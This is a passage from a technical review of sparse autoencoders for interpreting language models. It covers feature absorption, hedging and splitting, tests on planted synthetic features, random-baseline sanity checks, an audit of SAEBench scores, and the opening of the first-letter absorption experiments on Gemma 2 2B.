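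Partial absorption makes recall depend on the activation threshold. A user who counts any positive value as a detection would detect the parent latent in most of the child's cases. A user who ignores values below 0.3, perhaps because weak activations tend to match labels poorly, would miss it in nearly all of them.

The child doesn't even have to imply the parent in every case. In another experiment, 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present, which corresponds to $\delta \approx 0.33$. A rough calculation shows why the exceptions limit absorption without preventing it. Let $p_{01}$ be the probability that the child appears alone. For small $\delta$, absorption saves about $\lambda p_{11}\delta$ in penalty, but it wrongly adds some of the parent direction when the child is alone, which costs about $p_{01}\delta^2$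 in reconstruction error. The total is lowest at

$$\delta \approx \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\,p_{01}}$$

So a stronger penalty or rarer exceptions should produce more absorption. In toy models with imperfect co-occurrence, raising the penalty eventually stops the parent latent from firing at all.

All of these solutions need an encoder that differs from the decoder. The parent latent adds $f_1$ to the reconstruction but detects $f_1-\delta f_2$. If the SAE had to use the same weights for both, a latent with direction $f_1$ would get a value of 1 from both $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$, so no threshold could separate them. In toy models, tying the weights removes absorption even when ten features share nine dimensions, though the reconstruction is then no longer perfect. These models have only a handful of features, so the result doesn't show that tying would work on a language model.

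### What an optimal dictionary can contain

The proof by Chanin and colleagues compares dictionaries along one chosen path. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. He makes no assumption about how the data arose, but he drops the encoder and lets each input take whatever non-negative latent values minimise that objective.

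The result concerns what the other latents do while a given latent $d$ is silent. Rescale the value $z_j$ of each latent so that it averages zero over the data:

$$\tilde{z}_j = \frac{z_j}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]} - 1$$

This equals −1 whenever latent $j$ is off. Let $\theta_{dj}$ be the angle between the decoder directions of $d$ and $j$. For a pair of latents, the condition is

$$\min_{z_d=0} \tilde{z}_j \;\le\; -\cos\theta_{dj} \;\le\; \max_{z_d=0} \tilde{z}_j$$

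where the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which $d$ is silent. The full version applies to all latents at once. It requires the list of values $-\cos\theta_{dj}$ to be some weighted average of the lists of rescaled values observed while $d$ is off.

The faithful dictionary in the example fails this test. Whenever its parent latent is inactive, its child latent is too, so the child's rescaled value is always −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta=1$, which means the two latents must point in the same direction, but they are perpendicular. In the absorbing dictionary, $-\cos\theta$ is about −0.71. The child latent's rescaled value ranges from −1 to 19 when the parent is inactive, and the parent's ranges from −1 to 4 when the child is inactive. Both ranges include −0.71, so the absorbing dictionary passes.

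In general, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that turns on only when another latent with a different direction is active. If a model represents both "dog" and "labrador", a dictionary with a separate latent for each can't be optimal, however different their directions, because the "labrador" latent would turn on only when the "dog" latent does. Splitting and absorption both avoid this. Splitting replaces "dog" with a latent for each breed, while absorption keeps "labrador" and changes "dog" to "any other dog". Dorrell regards these as versions of the same solution, because both make nested categories mutually exclusive.

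Mutually exclusive categories easily satisfy the condition. If their directions are perpendicular, they only need to all be absent some of the time. Independent sparse features are also stable. So are many correlated features, provided that each sometimes takes its full range of values while the other is off. In a dictionary with enough latents, absorption therefore comes from one feature never or very rarely appearing without the other, not from correlation alone.

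We therefore can't infer much about a model's own hierarchy from the latents. If a dictionary has latents for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics, the model may still represent mathematics as a single property, because the training objective would have removed the mathematics latent even then.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on the eighth block of GPT-2 small, using web text. He found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents, or in samples of up to 100 latents tested together. When he applied the same SAE to other layers, he did find violations, and they were more frequent in layers further from the eighth. He also found pairwise violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but none on English Wikipedia. On French text, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a latent for words such as "as" and "like"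 fired.

The clean result on the training data is weaker evidence than 14 million pairs might suggest. Two perpendicular latents pass the test if, on even one token, the second fires at or above its overall average while the first is silent. A pair with a 5% exception rate, like the one in the partial absorption experiment, would easily pass. The test therefore rules out strict nesting but not near-nesting, and an SAE can pass it either because it has absorbed the hierarchies or because the model had none to absorb.

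The failures on distant data may matter more in practice. One latent in this SAE fired on islands and beaches in web text and on nested indentation in code. A label written from web text would poorly describe the latent's behavior on code, and a coverage figure computed on the training distribution would not reflect that error.

### Why splitting continues in wider dictionaries

Under an L1 penalty, no dictionary is wide enough to find every feature and stop splitting. Suppose two latents with unit directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ fire on an input with values $z_1$ and $z_2$. A new latent pointing along their sum could produce the same reconstruction with a penalty of $\|z_1w_1+z_2w_2\|$. By the triangle inequality, this is less than the original pair's penalty of $z_1+z_2$ unless the two directions are identical. So if adding latents carries no penalty of its own, adding one for the combination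 always lowers the total.

This affects even independent features. If "red" and "triangle" each appear on 10% of inputs, independently and in perpendicular directions, two latents recover them with an L1 penalty of 0.20. Adding a third latent for "red triangle", which fires on 1% of inputs, reduces the penalty to about 0.194 and lowers the recall of the "red" latent to 90%. Till described this incentive to create combined features in 2024, and Dorrell's analysis extends it to its limit.

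In that limit, an optimal dictionary activates at most one latent per input. Inputs can share a latent if they lie on the same ray from the SAE's bias $b$, meaning that they differ from $b$ in the same direction, though by different amounts. The dictionary needs one latent per ray, except for rays whose inputs are all so close to $b$ that encoding them isn't worth the penalty. It would reconstruct inputs almost perfectly with an L0 of at most 1, so it would score extremely well on the standard measures, even though it would resemble a list of memorised activations more than a set of reusable concepts.

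The same reasoning explains why, in SAEs for Gemma 2, latents that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens come in pairs with opposite decoder directions. Dorrell solved the case where the data vary along a line and found that when the penalty is small, the optimal $b$ is the median. If more than half the data are at the lowest value, so is the median, and one latent covers the rest. Otherwise the data extend in both directions from the median, and the dictionary needs two latents. A user might mistake these two halves of one quantity for separate concepts.

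No one trains SAEs anywhere near this limit. The proof that training would find the best solution requires up to $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ inputs, or about $5 \times 10^{17}$ for a billion tokens. The result is best read as showing the direction in which training pushes the dictionary. It doesn't give a width at which the dictionary would match the model's features, or an estimate of how much splitting to expect at the widths people use.

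### Hedging in a dictionary that is too narrow

If the dictionary in the first example has only one latent, it can't absorb, because absorption needs a separate latent for the child. Chanin and colleagues found in *Feature Hedging* that it hedges instead, mixing in some of the child, and the loss determines how much.

Let the single latent have direction $l = \cos\varphi\, f_1 + \sin\varphi\, f_2$ in both the encoder and the decoder. At $\varphi = 0$ it represents only the parent, and at 45 degrees it is an equal blend. The reconstruction is the projection of the input onto $l$, so the expected error is

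$$p_{10}\sin^2\varphi + p_{11}(1-\sin 2\varphi)$$

The first term is the cost of adding some of the child direction when the child is absent. The second is the error when both are present. Near $\varphi=0$, the first term grows only with the square of the angle while the second falls in proportion to it, so a small amount of blending always helps. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best angle:

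$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

For the running example, with $p_{10}=0.20$ and $p_{11}=0.05$, the best latent contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. This agrees with the ratio of about a quarter that Chanin and colleagues found when they trained an SAE on these frequencies. Mixing in the child makes the latent a less accurate representation of the parent, and the same change improves the coverage figure by reducing the error from 0.050 to 0.038 and raising explained variance from about 79% to 84%.

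Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss over the whole range of blends for two other sets of frequencies. When the parent appeared alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, the loss was lowest at a blend of the two features, with the child's share 0.30 times the parent's by the formula. When they reversed the frequencies, the minimum moved close to an equal blend, with a ratio of 0.85 by the formula. An L1 penalty of 0.1 did not noticeably move either minimum. The blended latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the pure one, so a penalty on activity does little to favor the pure one. Tying the weights doesn't help either, since hedging changes the encoder and the decoder in the same way.

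Hedging can occur without a hierarchy between features. If two features tend to appear together but can each appear alone, a single latent mixes them when the L1 penalty is weak, but can recover the first feature cleanly when the penalty is strong. If the features tend to avoid each other, the latent includes a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't remove it. If they are independent, the latent is clean, but the SAE's bias includes the second feature with a magnitude equal to that feature's frequency.

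Dorrell derives a similar conclusion for nested features from his optimality conditions. If "labrador" has no latent and never appears while the "dog" latent is off, an optimal dictionary must mix the labrador direction into "dog". A feature that varies widely while the existing latents are off can stay out of the dictionary without distorting them.

The effect of adding a second latent depends on how the features are related. When neither feature implied the other, the two-latent SAEs of Chanin and colleagues recovered both perfectly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. When one implied the other, the second latent removed the error that had made blending worthwhile, but it also allowed the child's latent to absorb the parent feature. In the running example, widening the dictionary from one latent to two raises explained variance from 84% to 100% and makes the parent latent's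 decoder direction pure, but lowers that latent's recall from 100% to 80%.

Real dictionaries are likely to show both hedging and absorption. They are too narrow to hold all of a model's features, so some latents hedge, but wide enough to hold many specific features, so some latents absorb. In the encoder, hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent, while absorption subtracts it. Some training methods try to balance these opposite effects.

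To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If old latents had been hedging, the new ones should take over some of what they contained, and the old decoder directions should shift along the new ones. Absorption shouldn't cause such a shift, because it leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged. They measured the shift and subtracted the amount expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the remaining shift was far larger at widths of 4,096 and below than at greater widths, but it was still above zero at the largest width tested, 65,536 latents. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took the most from an old latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link to style sheets, among other things.

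The trend with width fits the theory well, but the shift never reaches zero, which is harder to interpret. Trained latents tend to point in directions where activations vary. Any random drift in the old latents might also follow those directions, and if it does, random directions are too lenient a baseline.

### A threshold for merging children into their parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan et al., 2026) derives the exact point at which a shared direction gives a lower training loss than separate latents. It considers a family of related concepts, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear". Each child has the direction $v+\alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared "fruit" direction, $r_i$ is specific to that child, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. The vectors $v$ and $r_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. When $k$ children are present, the activation is $kv + \alpha\sum r_i$.

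The penalty here is $\lambda$ for each active latent. Coding every child separately gives no error and costs $\lambda k$. Using a single latent for $v$ costs only $\lambda$ but loses everything peculiar to the children, an error of $\alpha^2k$. The shared latent is at least as cheap when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, which means

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2=0.5$, the threshold is 1.0 for two children and 0.67 for four. At a penalty of 0.8, coding two children with separate latents gives a loss of 1.6, lower than the 1.8 from merging them into one shared latent. With four children, the shared latent gives the lower loss, 2.8 compared with 3.2 for separate latents.

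Zhang and colleagues call this outcome "absorption", but here the parent keeps its latent and the children lose theirs, whereas in absorption in the original sense, the child's latent fires on "short" and the parent's "starts with S" latent does not. The difference matters for coverage figures because merging always leaves a reconstruction error, so explained variance can reflect it, unlike absorption in the original sense. With four children and $\alpha^2=0.5$, for instance, merging removes 2 of the activation's 18 units of squared length.

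The threshold also comes from comparing only two options. A dictionary wide enough to have a latent for every combination of children would reconstruct the activation perfectly with one active latent, so it would beat both options at any penalty. *HiPACE* also considers dictionaries that mix parent and child-specific latents. In its synthetic tests, trained TopK SAEs switched strategy within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept both kinds of latent.

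The evidence from a language model is less direct. Zhang and colleagues tested families of nouns in SAEs for Pythia 160M. Using a measure fixed in advance, they predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the threshold and the degree of merging, but found +0.41, which they traced largely to family size. They then developed new measures that compare how well the dictionary's directions match the parent and the children. On families they had not used to choose these measures, the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, and random groupings of nouns did not reproduce them.

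That is reasonable evidence of a pattern, but it hardly tests the formula. The researchers set $k$ to the number of children in a family instead of the number present at once, although a token that names one fruit has $k=1$, for which the theory predicts no merging at any penalty. Most of the families were also similar in size. The factor $k/(k-1)$ varies only from 1.33 to 1.11 between four and ten children, and the analysis controlled for family size, so the correlation must come mainly from $\alpha^2$. The correlation may show only that families whose members differ more have a weaker shared direction.

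*HiPACE* also rules out hedging as an explanation because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents are closely aligned (median cosine 0.94). This treats hedging as a mismatch between the two directions, but in Chanin and colleagues' account hedging affects both in the same way, so a hedged latent would also show close alignment.

### The gap between optimal and trained dictionaries

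These theories describe which dictionaries have the lowest loss, but training may stop before it reaches one. The toy SAEs reach the absorbing solution, but they have only 4 to 12 latents, and their features are perpendicular by design. In a language model's dictionary, thousands of overlapping latents compete, and a latent may stay faithful only because training hasn't found the solution with lower loss.

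Dorrell also assumes that every input gets its ideal latent values, whereas an SAE's encoder must compute them in a single step from fixed weights. The two agree when all decoder directions are perpendicular, which limits the dictionary to as many latents as the activation has dimensions. They can also agree when no two directions point even partly the same way, which at most doubles that number. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the limit is 4,608 latents, but many of its published SAEs have around 16,000 or 65,000. Some gaps in a trained latent's firing may therefore come from an encoder that can't separate overlapping features rather than from absorption.

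The theories also assume the features are known. In the worked example, we know that the parent direction is present on all of the child's inputs, so it is an error when the parent latent doesn't fire on them. In a language model, we first have to show that the activation for "short" contains the same "starts with S" direction as the activations for other S words.

Even if all its assumptions held, the theory would not predict how much recall a particular latent loses, because that depends on which child features have their own latents. If words with dedicated latents made up 30% of the tokens that start with S, and those latents all fully absorbed the "starts with S" feature, the general latent's recall would be 70%. The share absorbed depends on the loss function, but also on the dictionary's width, the word frequencies and the course of training.

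## Experiments with planted features and random baselines

Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they can't check an SAE's latents against them. Some therefore build artificial activations. They choose a set of feature directions, decide which features are present in each sample and how strongly, and add up the corresponding vectors. They then train an SAE on the sums alone and compare its latents with the planted features.

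A latent can match a planted feature in its decoder (by pointing in the feature's direction), in its encoder (by firing when the feature is present), or in both. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) with 22 features that each had a latent pointing in a similar direction (a cosine above 0.90). Even in a well-trained dictionary, two of these latents never fired when their feature was present, and the number rose to as many as 17 in a degraded dictionary.

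### A benchmark with nested and correlated features

The toy models used to study absorption have about a dozen features at most. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, scaled the design up to 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions. Their program generates each sample in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature, with weak correlations between features, and marks a feature as present if its number exceeds a threshold set by the feature's frequency.
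2. It gives each present feature a size, typically between 4 and 5.
3. It removes any child whose parent is absent, keeps at most one child per parent, and scales that child by the strength of its parent.
4. It adds up the feature directions $d_i$, multiplied by their sizes $c_i$, and a fixed offset $b$:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

The hierarchy contains 10,880 of the features, in 128 trees with four children per parent and three levels below the root. The most common features appear in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%. A sample contains 34 features on average. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models are probably also narrower than the set of features they are meant to capture.

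Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45 and scored each latent as a detector of the feature closest to its decoder direction. Matryoshka SAEs did best, reaching an average F1 of about 0.88. They contain nested dictionaries, so the first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97, so the activations contained the information needed to detect these features. The comparison slightly favors the probes, since each had a threshold tuned to maximize its F1, while a latent counted as firing at any positive value.

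The 0.88 is an average over latents, so features without a matching latent don't lower it. Even if every latent matched a different feature, 12,288 features would have no matching latent. Counting those as zeros would reduce the average to at most 0.22, although most of the missing features would be rare.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best detectors but poor explained variance, while *matching pursuit* SAEs explained the most variance but had poor F1 scores. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, the explained variance of these SAEs rose while their F1 fell, because they used accidental overlaps between feature directions to reconstruct the activations without finding the features. This result gives some support to Bricken and colleagues,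 who avoided such powerful encoders because of a related worry.

Allowing more latents to be active (a higher L0) increased recall but lowered precision. No setting brought F1 close to that of the probes.

The benchmark could be used to measure absorption directly by comparing, for each parent feature with its own latent, how often the latent fires when a child is present and when none is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not report this comparison. Their average F1 reflects hedging, interference between features and badly placed thresholds as well as absorption, so we can't tell how much of the gap to the probes comes from absorption. They also tried a deeper hierarchy, with two children per parent and six levels, but reported only that the SAE types kept roughly the same order.

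Their evidence on hedging is more direct. When they strengthened the correlations between features, explained variance rose for every type except Matryoshka, and F1 fell slightly. Hedging would produce this pattern, but the effect was small, and they suspect that superposition and the hierarchy influenced the scores more.

### Good reconstruction without hierarchy or recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on what should have been an easier task. They planted 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy or correlation among the features and about 20 present per sample. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

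When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, as is likely in real data. Explained variance was about 71% for all four types. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

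Here, the share of features an SAE recovers is very different from the share of occurrences those features make up. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. That might be acceptable for studying typical text, but not for finding a rare concept.

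Unequal frequencies can't explain the failures in the first experiment. TopK's success shows that an almost perfect dictionary existed, so the other training procedures failed to find it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit of 20 latents per sample gives training fewer alternative solutions to settle on. This is a little surprising, because the number of features present varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK can adapt to that variation while TopK can't.

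None of this is absorption, because the features are independent. It also doesn't look like ordinary hedging, because the dictionary has room for every feature and there are no correlations to exploit. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its inputs well but recover features poorly for other reasons, so poor recovery in a language model's SAE is not by itself evidence of absorption.

### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

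Korznikov and colleagues next turned to real activations, where they could not measure recovery. They asked instead whether the usual scores fall when an SAE is prevented from learning some of its parts. Each of their baselines restricts a different part:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions throughout training, while the encoder learns normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
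- The frozen encoder keeps its random initial weights, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. Besides explained variance, they measured automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The k-sparse probes used one or five latents to classify texts by properties such as language or sentiment. They tested causal editing with RAVEL, which swaps some latent values between two inputs. A good edit might make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

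The following scores are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160. The frozen-decoder and frozen-encoder SAEs use the random initialisation that Korznikov and colleagues chose for their main comparisons.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
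| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random baselines. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability (against 0.90 for trained SAEs), 0.69 on sparse probing (against 0.72) and 0.73 on causal editing (against 0.72). The researchers conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs on all three measures, and that these scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

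The headline figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAEs on causal editing but is well behind on probing, where the frozen decoder is the best baseline. With three training runs per SAE, the trained version had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, higher single-latent probing accuracy in 21, and higher editing scores in 20. The remaining comparisons don't show that the two are equal, since a modest difference can easily go undetected with only three runs.

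We can learn little about causal editing from the other layers. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, trained and partly random SAEs all scored between about 0.48 and 0.53. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. Shi and colleagues therefore treat layer 12 as the informative comparison. Probing still worked at layer 19, where the gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline grew to 6% for BatchTopK and 9.5% for JumpReLU.

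### How random the baselines are

Every baseline still learns a lot. In both decoder baselines, the encoder trains freely and alone determines when each latent fires. Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when and how strongly latents fire, so a random decoder doesn't necessarily lower these scores if the encoder can still learn useful firing patterns.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows that these tests depend little on the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained Gemma 2 2B SAE among its latents, so that each latent added another one's direction to the reconstruction. He also made an SAE with entirely random weights and tuned its threshold to match the trained SAE's L0.

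| SAE | Sparse probing, five latents | Automated interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Entirely random | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The entirely random SAE did worse on all six of Chanin's tests, so the scores reflect something learned in training. But its probing score of 0.74 is high enough that a reader could mistake the SAE for a weak but meaningful dictionary.

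The shuffled decoder matters more for absorption. If shuffling every direction leaves the interpretability score at 0.79, we can't use that score to detect that a latent for "short" also carries the "starts with S" direction.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 allows substantial learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has practically no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature, which rules out a close match but still allows a partial one.

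Their results with tighter limits are better evidence for their view. When each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, its cosine similarity with any direction perpendicular to the start could be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but single-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, which is surprisingly little given how far the limit restricts what the decoder can learn.

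Other tests separate learned from random dictionaries much more clearly. Shi and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues tried to control which of two people GPT-2 small names at the end of a sentence by editing only a few latents. SAEs with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones. In their chess experiments, Karvonen and colleagues instead trained the control SAEs on a model with random weights. The average best F1 over board properties fell from 0.48 to 0.11, and the score for reconstructing the board from precise latents fell from 0.85 to 0.01.

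Both tests specify in advance what the latents have to achieve, but the chess test also had to account for pieces on their starting squares. Because there were many of these, latents scored 0.52 on reconstruction even at an early layer where probes found little information about the board. Excluding those squares lowered the score to 0.01.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. That seems right, because the baselines undermine the inference that features are correct if they have high interpretability and probing scores, but don't show that the trained SAEs' features are wrong.

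### An audit of the standard scores

Most of these scores come from SAEBench, a suite of eight tests for comparing SAE designs. Chanin audited six evaluations from the suite, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. He ran each one five times on the same Gemma SAE, changing only the random seed, to see how much the score varied by chance. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five results, he estimated that two single-run scores must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

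| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the 0.03 gap in single-latent probing (0.69 versus 0.72) would be too small to interpret if it came from one run of each SAE. The 0.03 gap in interpretability exceeds the threshold of 0.016, but that threshold is for 1,000 latents per SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 in a single run. With 200 latents, Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.010, which would raise the threshold to about 0.04. These small gaps therefore can't establish whether training helped.

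A repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and checked whether each score ranked them in order of true quality. He measured true quality by how closely the SAEs' directions matched the planted features and by how accurately their latents fired. The two scores in the last rows of the table did not rank the SAEs correctly.

*Spurious correlation removal* starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one that learned to recognise professions from data in which every doctor was male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender. With 10 latents switched off, the score correlated fairly well with the quality of the directions (rank correlation 0.65). With 500, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary for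 4,096 of the planted features, with exact directions and firing. Even at the standard setting of 10 latents, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

*Targeted probe perturbation* switches off the latents that matter most for one class, such as a profession, and tests whether probes for the other classes still work. At the standard setting, its score had a correlation of −0.03 with the quality of the directions. With 500 latents switched off, both scores also fell as SAEs for Gemma trained longer, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either score.

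Sparse probing did better. Its scores correlated with the quality of the directions at 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAE could be expected to hold. But probing accuracy reached its ceiling while the directions were still fairly inaccurate. With 16 latents per probe, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while the average cosine between latents and their matched features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

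Chanin could not run this check on automated interpretability or causal editing, because the planted features have no names or associated facts. Shi and colleagues point out that partly random SAEs came close to trained ones on some of the unchecked scores.

He also compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, training each version three times. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which absorption can leave unchanged.

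SAEBench also has an absorption score, but the audit omits it because the score diagnoses a specific fault rather than general quality. That is a fair reason to exclude it from a ranking of quality measures. But the audit does not estimate how noisy the score is or how closely it tracks true absorption, even though the planted hierarchies would allow such a test.

### How closely planted features resemble real ones

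Even if the planted features are unrealistic, one counterexample is enough to show that 71% explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery. But the recovery rate of 7 to 9% could be much higher or lower if the features were distributed differently.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. They built every feature in it as a fixed direction, as the theory behind SAEs assumes, so they argue that an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument holds only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other ways. They chose the degree of overlap between features with this in mind. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15, which they estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

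The data of Korznikov and colleagues are much more crowded. The corresponding cosine for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions is about 0.36. If 20 features of size 1 are present, the readout along an absent feature's direction is typically $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ in size. Around 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then have readouts at least as large as that of a typical present feature. An SAE that fails under these conditions might do better on real activations, although TopK recovered the directions anyway.

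TopK's success did not carry over to language models. On Gemma's activations, partly random versions of TopK were about as competitive as partly random versions of the other types. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's advantage came from the simplified data.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine between a planted feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's original experiments, which did not include TopK, Matryoshka latents matched the directions of the planted features best. The two studies matched latents to features differently and used different training settings. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso modified the training of their Matryoshka SAEs to reduce dead latents. The ranking of SAE types apparently depends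 on such details even when the planted features are the same.

Recovery can also depend on how the features were planted. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) placed 16 features in eight dimensions and trained SAEs on two versions of the same data, one with some directions stretched up to 100 times more than others. Each version could be converted exactly into the other, so they contained the same information. When Xiao and Wilson planted the features before the stretching, SAEs trained on the unstretched version recovered them with an average cosine of 0.84, compared with 0.50 for the stretched version. When they planted the features in the stretched version instead, the averages were 0.84 for the stretched version and 0.48 for the unstretched one. No one knows which version is the right one for a real model.

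The best evidence that SynthSAEBench is realistic is that it reproduces several patterns from language models. Matryoshka SAEs detect features well despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs do the reverse, supervised probes outperform both, and a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from this that results on the benchmark transfer to real SAEs. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only the order of a few designs and the direction of a few trends, and quite different sets of features might produce the same patterns.

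The benchmark paper acknowledges that the right number of features, strength of correlation and depth of hierarchy are unknown, and that some real features may not be single directions at all. The benchmark's hierarchy affects which features appear together and how strongly, but not their directions. A planted "labrador" feature would point in a random direction, no closer to "dog" than to anything else. If related concepts have similar directions in a language model, a child feature's activation already contains part of its parent's direction, and the benchmark can't show how that changes absorption.

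## Measurements on language models with the first-letter task

Researchers know every planted feature and when it is active, but planted features may not resemble those of a language model. To measure absorption in a real model, researchers need a concept whose presence they can check on every token. Few concepts allow this, because people may disagree about whether, for example, a sentence is sarcastic. People do agree on which letter a word starts with, so in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs on first letters.

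First letters also form a simple hierarchy with the words that start with them. The model has to learn a word's first letter from its training text, because its input identifies each token by number and doesn't include the spelling.

### Prompts, probes and latents

The study uses tokens that contain only English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt gives the model some solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. Gemma 2 2B identified first letters well for tokens of every length, although it became less accurate at spelling out whole tokens as they got longer.

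Chanin and colleagues recorded the activation at the word ("dog" in this example) and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens. They tested the probes and the SAEs on the other 20%, so a probe could not succeed just by memorising words. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on every layer of the model. Each SAE had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and their L0 values varied widely.

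For each letter, the researchers picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out clearly. Choosing the latent with a one-latent sparse probe instead gave nearly identical results, so a bad choice of latent probably doesn't explain the poor scores.

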